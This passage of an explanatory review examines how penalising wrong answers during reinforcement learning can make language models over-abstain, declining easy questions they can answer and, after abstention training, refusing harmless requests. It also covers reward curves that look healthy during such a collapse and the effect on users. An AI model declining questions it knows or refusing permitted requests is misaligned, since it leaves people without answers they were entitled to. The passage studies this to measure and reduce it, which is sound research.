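If the KL divergence were instead measured from the original model to the current one, the penalty would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, which would keep the model answering at least occasionally. In simulations, Che and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the model's parameters instead of its behaviour. With a good or moderate signal, the model then answered nearly as many questions as it should have, but with a weak signal it still answered none.

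### Why the reward curve looks healthy

The average training reward rises during a collapse, so a developer watching it would see an improvement. In the example with four hard questions for every easy one, a model that answers everything starts at about −2.4 points per question. As it answers less, it loses fewer points, and its average approaches zero. The ideal policy would earn only about 0.15 points more, so the reward graph would barely show that the model had stopped answering even the questions it knew.

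The theory predicts that the remaining loss is roughly inversely proportional to training time, so ten times as much training leaves about a tenth of the loss. The curve flattens just below zero, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary convergence. A developer who tracked the share of easy questions that the model answers would see the problem at once.

### When every penalty becomes 1

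When answers are rare, large and small penalties have the same effect under standard GRPO, because it divides each response's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, with a penalty of 9. The wrong answer is 7.875 below the average and the standard deviation is about 2.98, so its rating is −2.65. If the one answer were right, it would be 0.875 above the average and the standard deviation would be about 0.33, giving a rating of +2.65, so a loss of 9 points counts as much as a gain of 1.

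Che and colleagues therefore say that the effective penalty is 1 and the effective threshold is 50%, whatever penalty the designers chose. A penalty of 9, for example, sets the intended threshold at 90%. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, answering it loses 3 points on average, yet once answers are rare, training makes the model more likely to answer it. With a high penalty, the division leads to too many answers on such questions, but with no penalty and a small reward for abstaining, it raises the threshold and leads to too few.

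The effect fades once several responses in a group contain answers, because the size of the penalty starts to matter again. On questions between the two thresholds, training pushes the model towards answering when it answers very rarely and towards abstaining when it answers more often. If the model treats questions separately, its answer rate should settle at a level that depends mainly on the group size. Larger groups would produce fewer answers to these questions, even with the same penalty.

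Che and colleagues tested this on a small four-parameter decision rule, using answers that a real model generated and a program marked. When answers were rare, changing the penalty did not change the push, as predicted. Their experiments on complete language models used a method without the division, so the division cannot explain the collapses in those experiments.

### Testing the theory on language models

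In their main tests, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short factual questions. The model's first token had to signal either an answer or a refusal, and a refusal ended the response immediately. They could therefore read the probability of answering directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

In each of three runs with different random seeds, the median answer probability on 500 easy questions that the model hadn't trained on collapsed within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was no more than 0.00002. The forced-answer test, which used the same questions, showed that the model had stopped answering them but still could.

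To find the cause, they repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping those questions' KL anchor and the same random numbers. The median answer probability on the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. This is strong evidence that the penalties on hard questions, not the easy questions' own rewards, made the model stop answering easy ones.

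At the end of the collapsed runs, the researchers also used a test batch to measure how strongly the reward and the anchor affected updates to the model's parameters. The reward had no effect and the anchor almost none, while the reward still had a large effect in the comparison run. These measurements match the theory, but they don't show whether a different anchor would have prevented the language model's collapse, because the researchers tested other anchors only in simulations.

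The 7-billion-parameter version, which already declined about half of its answerable questions before training, behaved differently in a single run. Its median answer probability on the easy questions collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0. But the average probability ended at only 0.65, so the model would still have declined about 35% of the easy questions. In the comparison run without rewards on the hard questions, the median rose from 0.555 to 0.930 within ten steps and soon reached 1.000.

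The recovery fits the theory's prediction of a long plateau followed by an escape, but it was seen in only one run of one model. A developer who stopped training after 5,000 steps would have concluded that the collapse was permanent.

The experiments also made a collapse likely. Che and colleagues chose the question mix so that answering everything would lose points, and the penalty of 4.5 made those losses large. Both models came from the same family, and they chose between answering and refusing with a single token before working on the question. Most assistants can reason first and decline in their own words. The proofs don't cover an ordinary language model that uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer, but the models in the experiments worked this way and still collapsed.

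### Does low accuracy predict collapse?

The training runs by Wei and colleagues seem to contradict the theory. They rewarded correct answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and wrong answers with −1, which reduced errors without making the model stop answering. Che and colleagues offer two main explanations. First, the penalty in those runs was 1, so dividing by the standard deviation couldn't change the effective penalty. Second, the model could consult web pages, so its average accuracy may have been above the 50% threshold. They add that a rising average reward doesn't rule out a collapse.

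The published figures don't show whether the second reason applies. With web pages, Llama 3.1 8B got 48.8% of the questions right before training and declined about 7.7%. If it had answered every question, its accuracy would have been between 48.8% and about 56.5%, depending on how many of the declined questions it could answer.

The run with an abstention reward of 0.5 is harder to explain. Its rewards are equivalent to a penalty of 3 with no credit for abstaining, so the threshold is 75%, well above the highest possible starting accuracy. Yet the trained model declined only 34% of the questions. Neither the explanation based on a penalty of 1 nor the one based on high accuracy applies to this run.

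Che and colleagues didn't compare their accuracy condition with the other published reward sweeps, but the 39 runs in the previous section's table allow a rough check. The accuracy of the run that declined least can stand in for the model's average chance of being right. In 15 of the runs, the threshold was above that accuracy. Six of those runs declined more than 90% of the questions, but six others declined fewer than half. A low average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a collapse. This is consistent with the theory, in which low accuracy is only one of several necessary conditions.

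Accuracy was above the threshold in 22 runs and about equal to it in the other two. In only three of the 22 did the model decline more than 34% of the questions. All three runs trained a search agent from scratch with a small credit for declining. The stand-in is poor for these runs because it comes from an agent that had already learned to search. An untrained agent would have been less accurate. If it was right less than 5% of the time, the condition would have held at the start of all three runs, and they would not be counterexamples.

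This pattern alone can't confirm the theory, because an ideal test-taker would also decline more questions when its accuracy was low. For example, Qwen3-1.7B was right to decline nearly every medical question under a penalty of 10. Better evidence comes from runs where the model could clearly have scored higher, such as the puzzle run with a penalty of 20. Accuracy on the puzzles was 84%, below the threshold of 95%, so the condition held. It also held in the run with a penalty of 10, where the model stopped answering most of the easier puzzles and later started again, much as the theory predicts.

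Marking errors can make the condition hold when it otherwise wouldn't. With a penalty of 4.5, a model should answer a question it gets right 95% of the time. But if the marking program rejects 15% of its correct answers, its apparent accuracy falls to about 81%, just below the threshold, and answering loses points. Che and colleagues checked 3,600 of their program's verdicts by hand and found that it rejected correct answers far more often than it accepted wrong ones, though the errors were too small to change their conclusions. Larger errors of this kind might explain the collapse that Wei and colleagues saw with a rule-based marker.

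The timing of the decision may explain why the run with an abstention reward of 0.5 didn't collapse. Wei and colleagues told their model to reason step by step before giving a final answer or saying "I don't know", so it could examine the web pages first. This may have helped it separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The model in the collapse experiments had to choose whether to answer with its first token. Nobody has trained the same model on the same questions, having it decide before reasoning in one run and after reasoning in another.

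## Does the habit spread to other tasks and to harmless requests?

In experiments by Che and colleagues, penalties on hard questions made a model stop answering easy ones in the same training set. The habit could also spread beyond the training data. A model that learns to say "I don't know" about obscure facts might start declining arithmetic, or over-refuse, declining harmless requests as if they were unsafe. Researchers have seen signs of both after fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know". There is much less evidence on training with a ternary reward, but it suggests the habit spreads less.

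### Arithmetic after training on facts

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG's factual questions and tested them on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. They compared their ternary reward with several kinds of fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. For their version of R-Tuning, they sampled 256 responses to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know".

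| Training on factual questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% | 66.7 |
| Imitating correct answers only | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% | −67.4 |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% | −4.0 |
| Imitating the model's own reasoning, including "I don't know" | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% | 59.8 |
| Ternary reward | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 71.9 |

After R-Tuning, the model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The original model had solved 83.0%, so at least 74% of all the problems were solved by the original model but declined by the R-Tuned one.

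These 74 may not all be over-abstentions, because the R-Tuned model may no longer have been able to solve them. Fine-tuning without any "I don't know" examples cut the share of right answers to 16.3% (second row of the table). That model had learned to imitate answers without reasoning, which probably made it worse at multi-step problems. If R-Tuning did similar damage, declining was the better choice on most problems under a penalty of 1, and the R-Tuned model did score far higher than the one that kept answering. A forced-answer test would have shown how much ability the R-Tuned model had kept, but Wei and colleagues don't report one.

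Training on "I don't know" examples doesn't always have this effect. The model in the fourth row was also trained on such examples, but in its case the "I don't know" came at the end of reasoning the model had written itself. It declined only 0.9% of the arithmetic problems and lost little accuracy. However, this method also produced less abstention on the original subject. On CRAG without web pages, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B declined about 12% of questions, compared with 35% after R-Tuning.

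The ternary reward led to more abstention on CRAG than R-Tuning did, but it hardly affected arithmetic. The next table, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B declined when it had no documents to consult. Wei and colleagues don't say which model they tested on arithmetic, but most of their side experiments used Llama.

| Questions | Right before training | Declined after R-Tuning | Declined after ternary reward |
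|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, the training subject | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| NaturalQuestions | 44% | 32% | 25% |
| HotpotQA | 34% | 50% | 48% |
| MuSiQue | 11% | 70% | 76% |
| GSM8K arithmetic | 83% | 91% | 3% |

On the factual questions, both trained models abstained more where the original model had been less accurate. The model trained with the ternary reward did the same on arithmetic, but the R-Tuned model abstained most on the problems that were easiest for the original model.

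Several differences between the methods could explain this. R-Tuning fixes which questions get "I don't know" before training starts, whereas GRPO keeps adjusting to the model's current responses. With the ternary reward, the model also trains on its own reasoning instead of copying short answers, which may protect its arithmetic. For reinforcement learning, Wei and colleagues also used a learning rate five times lower than for R-Tuning and added a KL anchor. They didn't vary these factors separately.

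### When abstention spreads too little

Models trained with R-Tuning could also abstain too little on new questions. With access to Wikipedia passages, an R-Tuned Llama declined only about 3% of NaturalQuestions and got 47.5% wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned to abstain also struggled to do so in new subject areas.

A model may also learn to react to the format of a question. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes small models fine-tuned on examples of refusals. When a question offered an option to abstain, the models tended to choose it whether or not the question was answerable. A test without that option would have missed this habit, because most of the models answered ordinary four-option science questions as accurately as before.

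### How a safety penalty leads to over-refusal

A scoring rule with the same structure as the error penalty can cause over-refusal. Suppose a safe, helpful reply earns 1 point, a harmful one loses H points and a refusal earns nothing. Replying then scores better on average than refusing when the probability of harm is below 1/(1 + H), by the same calculation as for the answering threshold.

With a penalty of 99 points, a model that follows the rule refuses any request with more than a 1% chance of leading to harm. Given a hundred requests that each carry a 2% risk, it would refuse them all, although on average 98 would have been harmless. But the two penalties apply to different mistakes, so the shared formula doesn't show that training a model to avoid wrong answers will also make it refuse harmless requests.

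XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also includes unsafe prompts, so that a model can't do well by complying with everything. OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless prompts that look toxic, with a hard subset of 1,319. Liu and colleagues note that OR-Bench found a high correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

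XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six of them refused 0.4% to 2.8% of its safe prompts. The same models refused 6.2% to 32.8% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate on that subset, but a separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of the prompts sent to it. The classifier therefore caused about three-quarters of the refusals a user would see, and retraining the model with a different reward would not remove them.

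### Does abstention training increase over-refusal?

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They fine-tuned copies of three open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) to decline questions the models couldn't answer. They trained other copies on FalseReject, a dataset that teaches models to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones that look similar, and some copies on both, one after the other. The table shows how many safe XSTest prompts and ordinary trivia questions (TriviaQA) each copy declined.

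| Fine-tuning | Llama: safe prompts | Qwen: safe prompts | Gemma: safe prompts | Llama: trivia | Qwen: trivia | Gemma: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 35.3% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 24.5% | 12.2% |
| Abstention | 59.6% | 54.8% | 68.6% | 39.7% | 45.2% | 37.5% |
| Safety | 12.4% | 20.4% | 79.6% | 32.3% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| Abstention, then safety | 15.2% | 18.2% | 32.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% | 23.7% |
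| Safety, then abstention | 74.8% | 65.8% | 84.2% | 49.5% | 43.6% | 44.9% |

Llama's refusal rate on safe prompts more than doubled after it was trained to abstain, and Qwen's rose by about 20 percentage points. Gemma's fell, but the original Gemma had oddly refused more of the safe prompts (82.8%) than of the unsafe ones (78.0%). The original Llama's figures also look odd, since it refused every unsafe XSTest prompt but only 21% of those in AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. A language model judged the responses, so labelling errors may explain some of these figures. The direction of the change in Llama and Qwen is therefore more credible than its exact size.

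The effect also ran the other way, with safety training making all three models decline more trivia questions, even though FalseReject is designed to prevent needless refusals. Llama declined about 15 more questions per hundred and got 14.6 fewer right, while its errors barely changed. If the training didn't reduce Llama's knowledge, Llama would have got nearly all of the newly declined questions right. But its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 5.5 points, so it may have lost the ability to answer some of them.

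Models that learned to abstain before safety training refused fewer safe prompts than the original models did, and still refused at least 93.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. When safety training came first, all three models refused more safe prompts than the originals. When Son and colleagues mixed the two datasets in a single training run, the models also refused fewer safe prompts than the originals, but they answered fewer trivia questions correctly than the models that learned to abstain first. Training on harmless requests with helpful replies may therefore limit over-refusal, provided that abstention training doesn't come afterward.

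*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, found no such spread from abstention training. After fine-tuning or training on preferred responses, the models declined 83.9% to 94.9% of the questions in the main test of insufficient visual evidence. None of the trained versions refused any of 176 harmless requests to describe an image, and their accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, did not detectably change. But a request to describe an image looks nothing like a dangerous request, so this was an easier test than XSTest.

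All these experiments trained models on example responses or preferences. No published study seems to have run XSTest or OR-Bench before and after training with a ternary reward, so we don't know whether a penalty for wrong answers makes a model refuse harmless requests. We can't infer the answer from Son and colleagues' results, because R-Tuning and the ternary reward had such different effects on arithmetic.

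### Do "I don't know" and safety refusals share a mechanism?

If a model uses some of the same internal computations for both kinds of refusal, training one could change the other. Researchers look for this overlap in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. For each kind of refusal, they average the activations over prompts the model should decline and over similar prompts it should answer, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions measures how similar they are, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

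Son and colleagues found cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between the directions for missing knowledge and for safety. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a cosine of only 0.19 in another small model, Qwen3-4B. That is still more than chance, since two random directions in that model's 2,560-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative.

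The choice of prompts may explain much of the gap. Son and colleagues matched topics closely, for example by pairing a request for a fictional person's phone number with a request for a real person's. Both ask for private information, so the unanswerable one may also trigger a safety response. Itai and colleagues compared plainly harmful instructions with trivia questions about invented people and works. The teams also chose model layers differently. Son and colleagues report the layer where the directions were most alike, while Itai and colleagues report the layers where changing the activations affected behaviour most.

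Both teams also found that changing one kind of refusal could affect the other. In one of Itai and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B initially doubted that a film character existed. When its safety direction was weakened, it invented an answer, naming an actress for the role. The researchers warn that reducing excessive abstention in this way could also weaken safety.

The overlap is asymmetrical. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations. Without further training, it also told unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unanswerable questions did much worse on harmful requests, at 58% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that a model first computes whether to refuse and then, in its last layers, computes the reason. This might explain why safety training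 increased abstention on trivia in all three of their models, while abstention training increased over-refusal in only two. But we can't tell from similar directions which parts of a model a given kind of training will change.

Anthropic's research suggests that a single mechanism could affect whether a model answers many different questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and found a circuit that leads it to decline by default. When a question mentions a person or thing the model recognises, other features (patterns of activity with an identifiable meaning) suppress this circuit and the model answers. If a name seems familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, the circuit can still be suppressed, and the model may give a false answer. Presumably, a model could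 also over-abstain if the suppression is too weak for something it does know.

Ordinary assistant training may build on a mechanism already present in the model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found internal directions that distinguish known names from unknown ones in a model trained only to predict text. Changing these directions in the chat version could make it decline questions about known names or invent facts about unknown ones. A penalty for wrong answers might therefore strengthen an existing tendency to decline across many subjects, but neither study tested such a penalty.

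### Grading the whole reply

OpenAI has tried to reduce over-refusal in safety training by changing what it grades. Earlier training taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes the method used for GPT-5, which grades the helpfulness and safety of the whole response. A model can earn credit for a reply that explains a subject in general terms but leaves out the dangerous details. OpenAI reports that this made its models safer and more helpful, especially on questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

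Suppose a grader scores helpfulness and safety each from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two scores. A flat refusal is perfectly safe but gets only 0.1 for helpfulness, so it earns 0.1. A careful general explanation gets 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so it earns 0.7. A fully detailed reply earns 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. The detailed reply is the best choice when the risk of harm is below 30%, and the general explanation is best above that. Refusal is never the best choice here, whereas under the earlier rule with a penalty of 99, it was the best choice even at a 2% risk.

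The method carries over only partly to factual questions. An assistant that isn't sure when a railway station opened could name the decade or suggest where to look, and a grader could give partial credit for that. But a vague answer about the station can still be wrong, whereas leaving details out of a dangerous reply makes it safer. OpenAI's results concern safety training, so they don't show whether grading whole replies would reduce needless "I don't know" responses.

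## What does over-abstention cost the people who use an assistant?

When an assistant abstains more often, its users lose some right answers and avoid some wrong ones. The number of right answers lost for each error avoided measures this tradeoff.

Suppose a change in training costs users C right answers per hundred questions and spares them E errors. With abstentions counted as zero, the net score changes by

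λE − C,

which is positive only when

λ > C/E.

Extra abstention therefore helps a user only if the error penalty λ exceeds the number of right answers lost for each error avoided. For a user, λ is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If a right answer saves someone ten minutes and a wrong one wastes half an hour, λ is 3. That person is better off if the assistant loses two right answers for each error it avoids, but worse off if it loses four.

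If both versions of the assistant know the same things, the number of correct answers lost for each wrong answer avoided depends only on how often the newly declined answers would have been right. This ratio is 1 if half would have been right, 3 if three-quarters would have been and 9 if nine-tenths would have been. The same numbers, used as penalties for a wrong answer, produce answering thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, because the ratio applies the threshold rule to a whole group of questions. A group with a low ratio can therefore still include individual questions that the assistant should have answered.

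### What caution cost in three training studies

The table shows the losses and gains from caution, per hundred questions, in three of the training studies described earlier. The last column converts each new training reward into the error penalty that would set the same answering threshold if abstentions scored zero.

| Change | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Price of caution | Equivalent penalty |
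|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, medical exams: untrained to r = 0.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions: r = −0.5 to 0 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Wei and colleagues, same model: r = 0 to 0.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, search agent: r = 0 to 0.2 | 6.4 | 16.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues, search agent: r = 0.2 to 0.4 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
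| Zhang and colleagues, search agent: r = 0.4 to 0.6 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, search agent: r = 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4 |

In the medical case, the model already said "I don't know" on 7.3% of the questions before training. After training it declined 41%, and users lost about one right answer for each error they avoided. For a user with a λ of 1, the change makes almost no difference. A user with a λ of 9 gains about 136 points per hundred questions, while one with a λ of 0.5, which might suit a pub quiz, loses about 9.

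These figures are rough, because Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions. If each of the two figures were off by five points, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.9. The ratio also depends on which model is used for comparison, and it falls to about 0.4 when measured against the copy trained with r = −0.5. The ratio of 1.0 is higher because it includes accuracy that the model lost in training. It is the right figure for deciding whether to replace the untrained model, but it overstates the loss from abstention itself.

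In results from Wei and colleagues, the tradeoff worsened quickly as the abstention reward rose. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven errors for each right answer lost. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed more right answers than errors, so the second increase helps only users whose λ is above about 1.7.

For the search agents, the number of correct answers lost per wrong answer avoided rises from about 0.4 at the first step to 1.5 at the last, with a dip in between. The last step changed so few answers that its ratio is unreliable. Combining the last two steps gives a ratio of about 0.7. Over the whole range from r = 0 to r = 0.8, the ratio is 0.42, which would look worthwhile for a user with a λ of 1. A developer who compared only the two ends might miss that the final step was probably a bad one for that user.

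The number of right answers lost per error avoided rose most steeply in the mathematics models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained. With a penalty of 1 instead of none, the models gave up about one right answer for every five errors they avoided. When the penalty rose from 5 to 10, they gave up more than seven right answers for every error they avoided. By then they made few errors, so most of the answers they gave up were right.

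How much users lose to over-abstention also depends on what they ask. The next table compares Wei and colleagues' ternary reward (r = 0) with the reward that scored abstentions as errors, for Llama models that could consult documents.

| Questions | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Price of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, the training subject | 3.7 | 20.1 | 0.18 |
| NaturalQuestions | 5.8 | 15.6 | 0.37 |
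| HotpotQA | 10.6 | 22.1 | 0.48 |
| MuSiQue | 11.1 | 57.8 | 0.19 |

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, users lost almost three times as many right answers as on CRAG, and more than twice as many for each error avoided. All four ratios of right answers lost to errors avoided are still well below 1, so even a user with a modest λ would gain from this training. But a developer who measured the ratio only on the training subject would underestimate it for some other questions.

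### How people rate a refusal

People may mind getting no answer, even though the net score counts an abstention as neutral. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* with 599 adults in the United States. Each participant read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and rated the replies. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare a mix of correct answers, deliberately false answers and refusals.

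One of the five groups saw nine correct replies, nine false ones and no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals each and two saw four each, with the remaining replies split equally between correct and false. Within each pair, one group saw only a statement that the system couldn't answer. The other also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

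In all four groups that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Calculated from the published differences, average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5 was roughly 3.8 for correct answers and about 3.0 for false ones. The table gives average satisfaction with refusals.

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
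|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were rare, but by only 0.18 points when they were more frequent, an increase that could be due to chance. Without a reason, "I'm unable to answer" may have misled people, since it could mean that the system isn't allowed to answer. Part of the benefit of a reason may come from making clear that the system lacks information.

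On average, participants rated false answers about 0.8 points lower for accuracy than correct ones, again on a five-point scale, so they hadn't simply mistaken the false answers for correct ones. They were still more satisfied with false answers than with no answer.

Refusals didn't seem to lower people's opinion of the other replies. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group that saw two refusals with reasons. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from almost zero to 0.32. The low ratings of the refusals account for nearly all of the difference, because replacing two replies rated 3.38 with two rated 1.91 lowers the average across 18 replies by 0.16. By the same calculation, four refusals without reasons would lower the average by almost half a point.

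Participants also rated the system overall on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and rated their intention to use it in future. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the five groups.

Participants also didn't judge a refusing system's answers to be more accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people don't automatically take caution as a sign of discernment. But half of the answers were false in every group, so the refusing systems' answers were in fact no more accurate. The researchers rotated the refusals across the questions instead of placing them where an error was likely. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would notice if abstaining made an assistant's remaining answers more reliable.

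### Why satisfaction is not benefit

The participants didn't need the answers or act on them, so their ratings measure how an answer felt to read but not what happens when someone relies on it to take a medicine, sign a contract or catch a train.

In real use, people may never trace those consequences back to the answer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that users fail to catch plausible citations and confidently wrong answers, and suggests that people might stop checking facts if AI is right often enough. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which simulated characters invented answers to 52% of the unanswerable questions users asked them, and users accepted more than half of the invented answers.

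Satisfaction ratings can also affect training, because developers use human preferences as a reward. If a refusal scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1, a false answer would score about 0.7 based on the ratings in the experiment. A model trained on such ratings would be rewarded for false answers instead of penalized, so it would do best by never abstaining. Nahar and colleagues warn of this and argue that dissatisfaction alone isn't a good enough reason to make a system refuse less.

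This problem may affect some people more than others. The researchers measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, a trait that combines a wish for definite answers with a dislike of ambiguity. Participants who scored one standard deviation above the average preferred the system that never refused, by 0.41 points. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for participants one standard deviation below the average. An assistant that guessed more often would please these users but might also mislead them more.

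### Would users leave?

In September 2025, Wei Xing argued in *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public, that users would abandon an assistant that often declined to answer. If they moved to a rival that guessed, the cautious developer would lose customers and the users would get more errors, so even a well-chosen penalty for wrong answers could fail to protect users.

The experiment by Nahar and colleagues gives this objection some support, since people disliked individual refusals even when these came with a reason. But refusing up to 22% of the questions didn't significantly lower people's overall rating of the system, which included their intention to use it again. Nahar and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people found systems that withheld uncertain predictions as competent and trustworthy as systems that always gave a prediction.

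Neither result shows what people would do over months of use if they could easily switch to a rival assistant. Nahar and colleagues paid participants for a single session, which typically lasted about 17 minutes, and participants couldn't switch to another system. Most of them frequently used AI tools. Only a field test that recorded whether people came back could settle the question.

It is also uncertain how often an assistant would decline in ordinary use. The abstention rates of 50% or more in earlier sections come from tests of obscure facts or from small models on hard exams. An assistant that declined half of those questions might decline far fewer everyday requests, many of which ask for help with writing or for well-known facts. But if training had made it decline easy questions too, users would notice quickly.

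The usual reply to Xing's objection is that wrong answers do more harm than missing ones in fields such as medicine and law. Wei and colleagues argue that in such fields, a model that reliably abstains when unsure is far more trustworthy than one that answers more questions correctly but often invents answers. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI hallucinations, gives two examples of the harm. OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper inserted fabricated content into transcripts of medical conversations, and Air Canada's chatbot gave misleading information.

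These examples show that wrong answers can do serious harm, but abstaining might have done harm too. Someone who asks late at night whether two medicines are safe together might call a pharmacist after an "I don't know", or might take both anyway. Abstaining protects them if they call, but does little if they take both. A high penalty for wrong answers is easiest to justify where a wrong answer does serious harm and the user can get an answer elsewhere.

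The objection and the reply can both be right because they concern different uses. A general assistant with one fixed penalty for wrong answers has to treat quiz players and patients the same way, unless it can adapt to the stakes or give the answer and say that it is unsure.

### When someone else can take the question

The price of caution assumes that an abstention is worth nothing to the user. Suppose instead that it is worth r, on the scale where a right answer is worth 1. If the price of caution is P, extra abstention pays when

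λ > P − r(1 + P).

The additional term appears because each avoided error comes with P lost right answers, so the assistant makes 1 + P extra abstentions, each worth r. If P is 1 and an abstention wastes time worth 0.2, so that r is −0.2, λ must exceed 1.4. If the user can instead pass the question to someone else and r is 0.3, λ must exceed only 0.4. With P still at 1, once r is above 0.5, abstaining is better even when errors do no harm, because answering these questions would average only half a point each.

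Mohamadi and colleagues tested a version of this called cascading, which sends each question first to the model trained with the highest penalty. If that model abstains, the question goes to the model trained with the next highest penalty, and so on through penalties of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0. The process stops when a model answers.

The cascade got 88.1% of the logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars right, and used an average of 2.2 models per puzzle. The single model trained without a penalty, which always answers, got 84% right. The cascade was therefore better for a user who wants every puzzle answered.

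But the full cascade also gave more wrong answers. Its first model declined about a third of the puzzles and got less than 1% wrong, while the full cascade declined less than 1% and got 11.5% wrong. Passing the declined puzzles to the later models added roughly 22 right answers and 11 wrong ones per hundred puzzles, which helps only users whose λ is below about 2. With a λ of 10, the first model alone would score about 61 points per hundred puzzles and the full cascade about −27.

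A developer could use the mathematics results to choose where to stop. The table compares three ways of answering, using error rates from the paper. The sixteen samples all come from the model trained without a penalty, and the most common answer among them becomes the final answer.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade without the last model | 88.54% | 6.86% | 4.60% | 1.53 |
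| Full cascade | 89.97% | 9.96% | about 0.1% | 1.58 |
| Majority vote over 16 samples | 91.05% | not reported | not reported | 16 |

Leaving out the cascade's last model loses 1.43 right answers per hundred questions and avoids 3.10 errors, or 0.46 right answers lost per error avoided. A user with a λ of 1, who weighs an error and a right answer equally, is therefore better off with an "I don't know" than with the last model's answer. The majority vote answers slightly more questions correctly than either cascade but needs about ten times as many queries.

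Sometimes asking the same model again helps. When the model trained with a penalty of 1 retried the puzzles it had declined, it added 15 right answers and 4 wrong ones per hundred puzzles. Accepting its first "I don't know" therefore meant giving up 3.75 right answers for each wrong one avoided. A user whose λ is below 3.75 would do better to ask again, if the extra attempts take little time or money.

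On the mathematics problems, allowing up to 16 attempts raised the same model's share of right answers from 87.6% to 90.3%, with an average of 1.43 queries. The model had declined only about 6% of these problems, so there was less room for improvement.

A cascade, which passes hard questions from one model to the next, requires a developer to train and maintain several models, and hard questions take longer to answer because they pass through more of them. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that handing questions to human experts could be far more valuable than handing them to other models, but they didn't test this. A hospital could send the questions its assistant declines to a specialist, though this would take up the specialist's time. Someone who uses an assistant because they can't reach a specialist would be left without an answer that the assistant could have given.

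### Could the cost fall unequally?

Zhang and colleagues say their method, which sets the reward for declining according to a model's estimated chance of being right, might lead to more abstentions on topics related to minority cultures and in less widely used languages. Models often perform worse in these areas, so people who ask about these topics or in these languages might repeatedly receive "not enough information". This remains a hypothesis, because they trained and tested their agents on standard question sets with Wikipedia as the source and didn't compare topics or languages.

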